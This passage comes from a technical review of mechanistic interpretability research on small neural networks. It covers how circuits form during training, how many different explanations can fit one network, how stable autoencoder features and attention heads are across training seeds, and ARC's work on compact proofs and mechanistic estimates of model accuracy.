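Suppression alone could mislead, because the extra term might also interfere with other things the heads do. Changing the timing helps, because if grammar improves later whenever the connections form later, general damage is a less likely explanation. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the timing experiment as confirming that the structure caused the grammatical improvement. In the opposite kind of test, Olsson and colleagues had made induction heads easier to form, and in-context learning appeared earlier.

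Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific account of AI needs such tests. Most interpretability researchers ask why a finished model gave a certain output, and Biderman and colleagues want them to ask why training produced the behaviour. They propose three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a property before training ends, changing it during training, and designing training so that the property reliably appears.

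Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single class of input. These neurons looked like a promising way to understand networks, but later work found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network would have overestimated their importance. Biderman and colleagues also cite Li and others, who trained hundreds of small models and linked particular attention patterns to how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs.

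The argument is stronger for claims about why an ability develops than for claims about what a finished model computes. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the bracket model's mistakes without changing its training, and knowing how the circuit had formed wouldn't have made those predictions more accurate.

Training tests also need repeated runs. If a quarter of ordinary runs fail to learn an ability, as in the two-layer counting models, one failure after suppressing a structure is weak evidence that the structure was necessary. Three failures in a row would still happen by chance about 1.6 per cent of the time, and smaller effects would take many more runs to detect. Small models make repeated runs practical, since each of the counting runs took less than two hours on one graphics card.

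## Whether two analyses, or two runs, give the same explanation

Two researchers may explain the same small model differently because one of them made a mistake or because both explanations fit the model. If they trained separate copies, the copies may also work differently. Before concluding that they do, the researchers need to know whether their method gives the same result twice on one model, and whether other methods give that result too. When Drori pruned a single model repeatedly, the resulting circuits often followed a rule the model itself did not use, so the analysis alone can cause a disagreement.

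### Every explanation of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a plain MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively. It learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

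An explanation has to state which parts of the network perform the task and what those parts compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed all the consistent ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in total.

A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Both interpretations can remain valid if other neurons supply the information that each one leaves out.

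Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. They accepted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons in the network. XOR has 56 formulas at this network's depth. They tried only two, and both passed this test perfectly, with 159 ways of mapping them onto the network.

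When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

XOR is unusually easy to match by chance. Two binary inputs have four combinations and therefore only 16 possible functions, so a subnetwork that computed one of them at random would match XOR one time in 16. A language task with thousands of different prompts rules out far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the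 last few layers alone.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2, but researchers can search for a second one that differs from the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the indirect-object task, the one about Mary and John. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

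| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the set | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with only these connections | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with all the other connections | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A common measure of the overlap between two sets is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = (number in both sets) / (number in at least one set)

Sets A and B share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either set, so J is 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. They also found a good set of just three connections, and could still find other good sets after banning any one of the three.

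They conclude that GPT-2 normally contains many mechanisms for the task, each able to do it independently. This is a stronger claim than the earlier one about backup heads, which become important only when a researcher removes the main heads.

The last row of the table makes this conclusion doubtful. Removing set A leaves 1,193 of set B's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model then picks the right name less than half the time. So B doesn't work as an independent mechanism inside the rest of the model. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the other connections outweigh B's effect. The search also has the weakness that Drori found in pruning. The results show that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being unique, but they are weaker evidence that the model has many separate mechanisms.

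### Running the same method twice

Researchers can also get different circuits without looking for alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces this to three steps in most automated methods, which score each connection on individual texts, average the scores over a sample, and keep the connections whose average is above a cut-off. The scores vary from text to text, even when researchers measure them exactly by patching, so a new sample gives a different average. Small changes in the average can then move connections across the cut-off and change the circuit.

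If the cut-off is 0.100, a connection with a true average of 0.101 and a standard error of 0.010 will be in the circuit for about 54 per cent of samples. If hundreds of connections lie this close to the cut-off, two samples will give visibly different circuits even though the model is the same. The most important connections may still be stable, but the measures in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* do not show whether they are, because they count all connections equally.

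Better scoring can make circuit discovery more consistent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests a modified method on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. Across repeated samples, the modified method's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as those from EAP-IG, the standard method based on averaged gradients, and were about equally faithful. This suggests that some of the instability comes from the method rather than the model.

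### Different inputs, different circuits

A model may process different kinds of sentences differently even within one task, such as naming the indirect object. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this with variants that keep a task's rule but change surface features, such as the number of people in the sentence. It compares 136 pairs of variants, each pair from the same task. In 86 pairs, the circuit for one variant worked on the other, but not vice versa. In these cases, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The evidence that the mechanisms differ is stronger when neither circuit works on the other variant.

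Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached the opposite conclusion for a simpler change. In their copying task, the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

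The circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted for different token-frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues could also swap internal activations between bands. Repeated extractions within one band differed too, which suggests that the method returns one of many sets of connections that do the same thing.

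A failure to find different mechanisms could mean the tests were too weak, so Makou and colleagues checked them on models with two known mechanisms. They trained each small transformer to follow two rules, with a cue determining whether it should copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result for copying much more convincing. The tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they did not cover specialization within a component.

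The two studies are compatible, because changing a sentence's structure may require a different computation, while changing the frequency of its tokens does not. In both cases, testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the other gives better evidence than comparing their lists of connections.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how the researcher runs it. A looser test keeps all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the method rejected. If the method selects three of a head's 200 outgoing connections, this test keeps all 200. Makou and colleagues found that this test could raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hides the differences between circuits.

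### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit should recur across examples of a task and differ from the circuits for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties consistency and specificity, and measures both on six tasks, including addition and the indirect-object task, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. These models are larger than the ones considered here, but in small models, too, the units of a circuit can be either attention heads and whole MLPs or individual MLP neurons. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs in total, and 36,864 MLP neurons.

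For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. Consistency is then

reuse = average over examples of (units also in the task's circuit) / (units in the example's circuit)

Using EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6 per cent for heads and whole MLPs but only 3.9 per cent for individual neurons.

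To measure specificity, they removed a task's own circuit and compared the damage with that from removing the circuits of other tasks:

gap = (drop in accuracy without its own circuit) − (average drop without another task's circuit)

For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing the addition circuit, for instance, would typically hurt addition barely more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Heads and MLPs are thus consistent partly because the same MLPs appear in every circuit. The neurons that distinguish tasks vary too much between examples to give a compact description of a task.

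Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another way of passing importance back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. With EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. If each circuit had 100 components, the two methods' circuits would share about 37 and the two tasks' circuits about 72. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If two models are reported to have different circuits, it is worth checking that the same method found both.

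### Autoencoders trained with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders have random seeds of their own. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 dictionary entries each. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the initial weights.

Entry 7 in one dictionary has no special relation to entry 7 in the other, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the entries. They used an algorithm that pairs each entry with a different entry in the other dictionary and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it separately on the directions the entries read and the directions they write. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both, meaning the directions are at most about 46 degrees apart.

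Two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their dictionary entries. When nine were compared, about 35 per cent of the entries in one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries or more active entries, and higher with longer training. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, overlap was 30 per cent with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries. Autoencoders trained with an activity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones.

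Unshared entries tended to be harder to interpret, but some had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated. A researcher who trains one autoencoder will therefore miss some interpretable entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

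Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the entries that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2, with 16,384 entries each, and estimated for each entry i

pᵢ = (number of other autoencoders with a matching entry) / 95

The average was about 0.75, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure. The two are hard to compare because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different model, and matched only the directions that entries write. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

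The unstable entries mattered less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable entries, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable entries for every stable one to allow for the lower activity, but removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the copied activations and to GPT-2's predictions.

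They suggest that many unstable entries are different ways of describing the same region. Suppose one dictionary has the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and one in the other is 0.67, so none of the three would count as shared.

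In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run largely lay in the space spanned by those from another. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the space has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random direction would have around 60 per cent of its squared length inside it. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognize unstable entries by their directions in one run and did nearly as well on other runs. In artificial data, the autoencoders also recovered the right low-dimensional space without recovering the individual features in it.

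Combining runs can make a dictionary more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as an ordinary autoencoder.

### Attention heads across training runs

When the language model itself is retrained with a new seed, researchers have to match heads across runs by what they do rather than by their index numbers. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style models with 7 to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds for each smaller design and 5 for the GPT-2 small design. They compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on the same prompts. A head's stability is its similarity to its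 best match in the same layer of another run, averaged over runs.

In a model with eight layers of eight attention heads, the heads' average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in one of the middle layers. The middle layers varied more in deeper models. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads considerably more stable, so weight decay can affect how well an explanation carries over to another run. The residual stream was more stable than the heads.

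A similarity of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of a head's behaviour is the same, because the first token can attend only to itself, which gives every head the same first row. In a two-token prompt, if the second token attends fully to the first in one head and fully to itself in another, the patterns are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is still 0.5. In a 50-token prompt, heads that disagreed this completely on every later token would score only 0.02. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, and part of this fall may come from the measure.

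The small Pythia models show what tends to stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The score for head h on a sentence of n tokens is

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σᵢ Aₕ(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n

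where Aₕ(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it. Such heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all the models, slightly earlier in larger ones. Their layer was less predictable. At 14 million parameters, they usually formed in the third or fourth of the six layers, depending on the seed.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for words with several meanings, such as "lamb", which the preceding word marks as food in "marinated lamb" and as an animal in "friendly lamb". In all nine 14-million-parameter runs, attention from "lamb" to the word before it changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head where this attention was strongest was in the third layer in about half the runs and the fourth in the rest.

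These heads may not be specialists in word meaning. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the main 14-million-parameter model attended to "of" instead. Ablating the two heads made that model worse at separating meanings, but the comparison across seeds covers only attention patterns and performance, so it is still unknown whether the matching heads do the same job in every run. The shared training schedule may partly explain the similar timing.

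Trott suggests specifying how two circuits are the same. They may have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Previous-token heads match well across runs in timing but less well in depth. Checking whether they have the same function would require ablation tests in each run.

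This fits an earlier result from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), in which Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and others followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models. As Trott notes, the circuits developed along similar paths in models of different sizes. A researcher can therefore reasonably expect the same kind of head to form at a similar time in another Pythia model, but has to search for its location again.

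### Deciding whether two networks work the same way

To compare two circuits by hand, someone must first explain both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require a description of either algorithm. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Checking every model is impossible, so the test uses a sample. It starts with two models and makes variants of each by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of one of its own variants or to those of the other model. Two sets of activations count as close if a linear transformation can map one to the other with little error.

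Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from either side. If s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the model's own variant is closer in all 20, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0, so the models look different. If it is closer in 11, congruity is 0.9, because the test barely distinguishes the other model from a variant.

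Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known algorithms: deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. For n = 3, the answer is yes for 3, 1, 2 and no for 1, 2, 2. One approach sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3. Another looks for duplicates, since three numbers between 1 and 3 with no duplicates must include all of them. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand for four sorting methods and two counting methods, with n = 10, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same method had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score also reflected partial similarity.

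They then applied the test to the indirect-object task. Tigges and others had found that Pythia models of different sizes use a similar circuit for this task, which differs from GPT-2's. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could explain Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

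The test has two problems when applied to language models, where it matters most. Making variants of a model requires already knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and which ones are judged to lie outside depends on the method and the sample. The model families also differ in training data and other respects, so their activations might differ even if the models used the same algorithm. The hand-built networks avoid both problems because their algorithms are known.

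### Many mechanisms or many descriptions?

One response is that if thousands of explanations fit equally well, publishing one tells us little about the model. Another is that the differences between explanations are often harmless. For example, the programs (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) take different steps, but knowing one is enough to understand the calculation, apart from rounding.

Some of the disagreements disappear in a more detailed description. The neuron that can be read as OR or as AND counts how many inputs are 1, and both readings follow from that. Autoencoder entries that span the same space can likewise be two descriptions of the same activations. The copying circuits work on one another's inputs, which also suggests that their differences are only apparent. Other differences are real. The Clock and Pizza networks fail differently when a researcher removes some of their circles.

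How much it matters that explanations differ depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may need only to predict or control a model, and several can do that equally well. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour also has to know whether two circuits describe the same mechanism. If they do, disabling either should be enough, but if they are independent, the one left intact may still produce the behaviour.

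A researcher can find out which is the case by looking for inputs on which the two circuits give different answers when run alone, and then running the complete model on those inputs, as Drori did with his sentences about two people. If the two explanations always give the same answers, interventions can still distinguish them. In the indirect-object task, for example, the researcher could change the information about the repeated name in one circuit and check whether the corresponding information changes in the other. If it doesn't, and the model still gives the original answer, the second circuit is probably a separate route to the answer.

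A researcher comparing two training runs should also repeat the analysis several times on each run, with new text samples and new analysis seeds. If circuits from different runs differ no more than circuits from repeated analyses of the same run, the comparison gives no evidence that the runs work differently.

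## What it would take to understand a tiny model completely

A builder who has the code, the training data and every weight can compute a small model's output for any input and even reproduce the model exactly, as Thomas did. The builder may still have no shorter explanation of why the model works.

Many circuits can fit the same network, so identifying one doesn't completely explain the network. Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation with modular addition, but they judged their explanations mainly by how well formulas matched the network's outputs. A stricter standard would require an explanation to let someone work out the model's accuracy from its weights with less effort than testing the model would take.

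### Proving how accurate a model is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. Each model has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It has 8,320 parameters: 2,048 in the token embedding, 2,048 in the unembedding, 4,096 in the head's four matrices and 128 in the position embedding.

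The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight by e^1.236 ≈ 3.44. If the input is 39, 40, 39, 39, the 40 gets a weight of 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent, slightly more than the three 39s combined.

The model has only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. This proves the model's exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to skip most of this computation. It assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the model's actual accuracy.

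| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Test only simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. For the input 10, 20, 50, 30, it checks simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, which keep the same largest and last numbers. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original input, which is a mixture of them.

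The shorter proofs save more work by finding the worst case for each part of the calculation separately, but this can be too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 5 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while another contributes 0 when y = 1 and 5 when y = 2. The total is always 5, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking the minimums. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same computation.

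The guarantee also measures how well the explanation fits the model. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and the guarantees tended to be higher for models where this was closer to true. Even in the type of proof with the clearest trend, though, how closely the assumption held accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced them. Such grades could help researchers choose between explanations that fit the same network, though two different explanations could get the same grade.

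The main difficulty is that small unexplained errors can add up. If 100 errors of 0.01 all have the same sign, they total 1, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the larger total unless someone can explain why it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Their models had no MLPs or normalization, and the problem is likely to be worse in deeper models. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

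### Estimating accuracy by deduction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, takes this approach. It wants to deduce what it calls a mechanistic estimate from the structure of a model. The usual alternative is to test a random sample of inputs and assume the others are similar.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with an extreme case. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but someone tries 100 inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. If the inputs are 20 bits long, the mechanistic estimate would be 100 / 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This estimate would be badly wrong if the output were always 1, but ARC believes that such a regularity would have a short explanation,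 and that a good estimate would use it.

Knowing the structure can also save much computation. Suppose a failure requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure rate is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could measure each separately, using about 3 million runs in total.

ARC judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. One compares their squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a model is right with probability p, testing N random inputs gives an average squared error of

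p(1 − p) / N

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, given an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the size of the model. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Because an explanation could just include the model's accuracy, the method must also work for randomly chosen questions about the model, such as its average output when some of the inputs have particular values. The principle isn't fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

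The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much of the model's success remains a coincidence. An event with probability P has a surprise of −log₂ P bits, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 coincidence has 10. The total is

surprise in the explanation + surprise remaining after the explanation

An explanation adds surprise when it depends on a fact about the weights that could easily have been different. Suppose a model answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If it were guessing, this result would have a surprise of 20 bits. An explanation that makes the correct answers certain, but relies on six weights having the right sign, reduces the total to 6 bits, one for each sign. A long list of special cases would not reduce the total much, because each case adds its own surprise.

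ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. Roughly, the explanation should contain no more coincidences than training had to produce.

### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a test of this standard. The three models ARC analyses in detail are all recurrent networks. They have no attention, and read their inputs one at a time while updating a short list of numbers called the hidden state.

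The task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. A model with d hidden neurons and n inputs computes

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0

logits = W_oh hₙ

The input matrix W_hi has d entries, the hidden matrix W_hh has d², and the output matrix W_oh has nd. With no biases, the total is d + d² + nd, or d(d + n + 1).

| Hidden neurons | Inputs | Calculation | Parameters | Accuracy |
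|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 5 | 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 × 8 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 × 27 | 432 | 95.3% |

With two inputs, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter model led to a hand-built version that is always right:

W_hi = [1; −1], W_hh = [−1 1; 1 −1], W_oh = [1 −1; −1 1]

For the inputs 3 and 1, it works as follows.

1. The first input gives (3, −3), and the ReLU sets the negative number to zero. The hidden state is (3, 0).
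2. The hidden matrix turns this into (−3, 3), and the second input adds (1, −1). The sum is (−2, 2), so the new hidden state is (0, 2).
3. The output matrix gives logits of (−2, 2). The second is larger, so the model picks the second position, which holds the 1.

The same steps work for any two numbers. After the first input, the hidden state is (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)), and the difference between its two entries is x₀. The next step therefore gives (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁) before the ReLU, and the logits equal these values. So the larger logit is always at the position of the smaller number. This argument explains the hand-built model completely, without any need for testing.

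After rescaling, the trained model's weights have the same signs but different sizes, and the model makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC describes the difference between its two logits as

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs are in. The model should change its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, which lie around the line x₀ = x₁, the two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The model therefore changes its answer slightly to one side of the line.

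The error rate follows from the geometry. In each of these two regions, the wrong answers fill a thin wedge with an angle of about ½ × 1/2,048 radians. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the combined angle divided by a full circle:

(1 / 2,048) / 2π ≈ 1 / 13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate, and it took only a few operations to compute. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

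The surprise comes from the facts about the weights that ARC had to check:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four hidden weights is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling the neurons adds no surprise, because it works for any weights. The calculation predicts the error rate so closely that almost no surprise remains after the explanation.

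ARC says the 40 bits plausibly match the amount of optimization that selected the model, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. This is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody measured how much optimization was needed. The number of bits in the weights gives only an upper limit, which is 320 if each weight takes 32 bits. The error estimate is therefore much better supported than the claim of full understanding.

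### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC checked the regions of the ten-parameter model one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this soon becomes impractical, and the checks would add too much surprise. For the 32-parameter model, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries in the weights. It produced two estimates of the model's accuracy, which needed different amounts of computation and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model but is less sure than with the smaller one. It also built a better model by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

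The 432-parameter model reads ten numbers, and ARC could explain only part of it. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Their weights are approximately

N2 ← ReLU(N2 + N4)

N4 ← ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest input exceeded it. Their sum is the running maximum. If the inputs begin 2, 5, 3, the two neurons take the values (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0), which sum to 2, 5 and 5.

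Neuron 7 uses this sum to compute how far the latest input falls below the maximum. Neuron 6 does almost the same but leaves out the input just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the input before that. These "leave-one-out" maximums are useful for this task because if leaving out one number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest.

ARC used this idea to build a model that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99 per cent of the time. But this model needs 22 hidden neurons (22 × 33 = 726 parameters), so the trained model must do something different with its 16 neurons. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC did not explain have many strong connections. ARC also did not work out how the small errors in its approximate weights affect the result. It therefore has a good algorithm for the task and a partial description of the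 trained model, but cannot deduce that the trained model is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

ARC has challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that is as good as sampling. This is difficult partly because sampling is so cheap. One run of the model takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, a trivial amount for a modern computer. They give the accuracy with a typical error of

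√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate could be this close by luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many copies of the model with noise added to their weights, or better still on models trained from different seeds.

### What other people found in the model

Several readers tried to explain the 432-parameter model. One fitted a simple formula to the activity of four of its neurons, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in that activity, though less on some subsets of inputs. This reader had not yet worked out how the weights produce the pattern, or how the model tracks the second-largest number's position.

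Another reader, Martin Keane, set every input except the two largest to zero. This raised the model's accuracy to 100 per cent and made its behavior easier to follow. He found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the model reads the list, and that the output matrix converts the position on the spiral into an answer. A smaller adjustment distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does.

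ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of the model's accuracy. He would need to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the model ran. Keane then recorded which neurons the ReLU sets to zero at each step. Given this pattern, every step is linear, so all the steps after the second of the two large numbers combine into a single matrix. Each pair of positions has a different matrix, which makes 90 matrices for a list of ten.

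This is real progress in describing the model, but it doesn't yet meet ARC's request. The model is always right on the simplified lists but wrong 4.7 per cent of the time on ordinary ones, so its mistakes must depend on the eight numbers that Keane set to zero. An estimate of the model's accuracy has to include the effects of those numbers.

### Progress on random networks

ARC's main advance since then concerns much larger, untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it.

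The first layer shows how this is possible. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a neuron with weights w receives a normally distributed number with standard deviation ‖w‖. Its average output after the ReLU is then exactly

‖w‖ / √(2π)

For w = (3, 4), this is 5 / 2.51 ≈ 1.99. In later layers the numbers are no longer exactly normally distributed, so the method also tracks how the neurons vary together and how far their distribution departs from normal. These departures are small in wide networks because each neuron adds up many small contributions.

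For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many operations as sampling to reach the same error. The advantage was greater with two hidden layers, but with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it could estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error below 30 per cent, whereas that many samples would usually not include a single case. These savings are in arithmetic operations, and the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

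A network of this size has 327,680 weights, over 700 times as many as the trained model that ARC could not explain, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard this kind of estimate is. In a random network, most of the details average out. Training can make particular combinations of neurons important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to follow. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests supplying this information as "advice" that a program would update at every training step, but ARC expects this to be much more difficult. ARC's next public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, is also about random networks, according to its announcement.

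### Is complete understanding the right goal?

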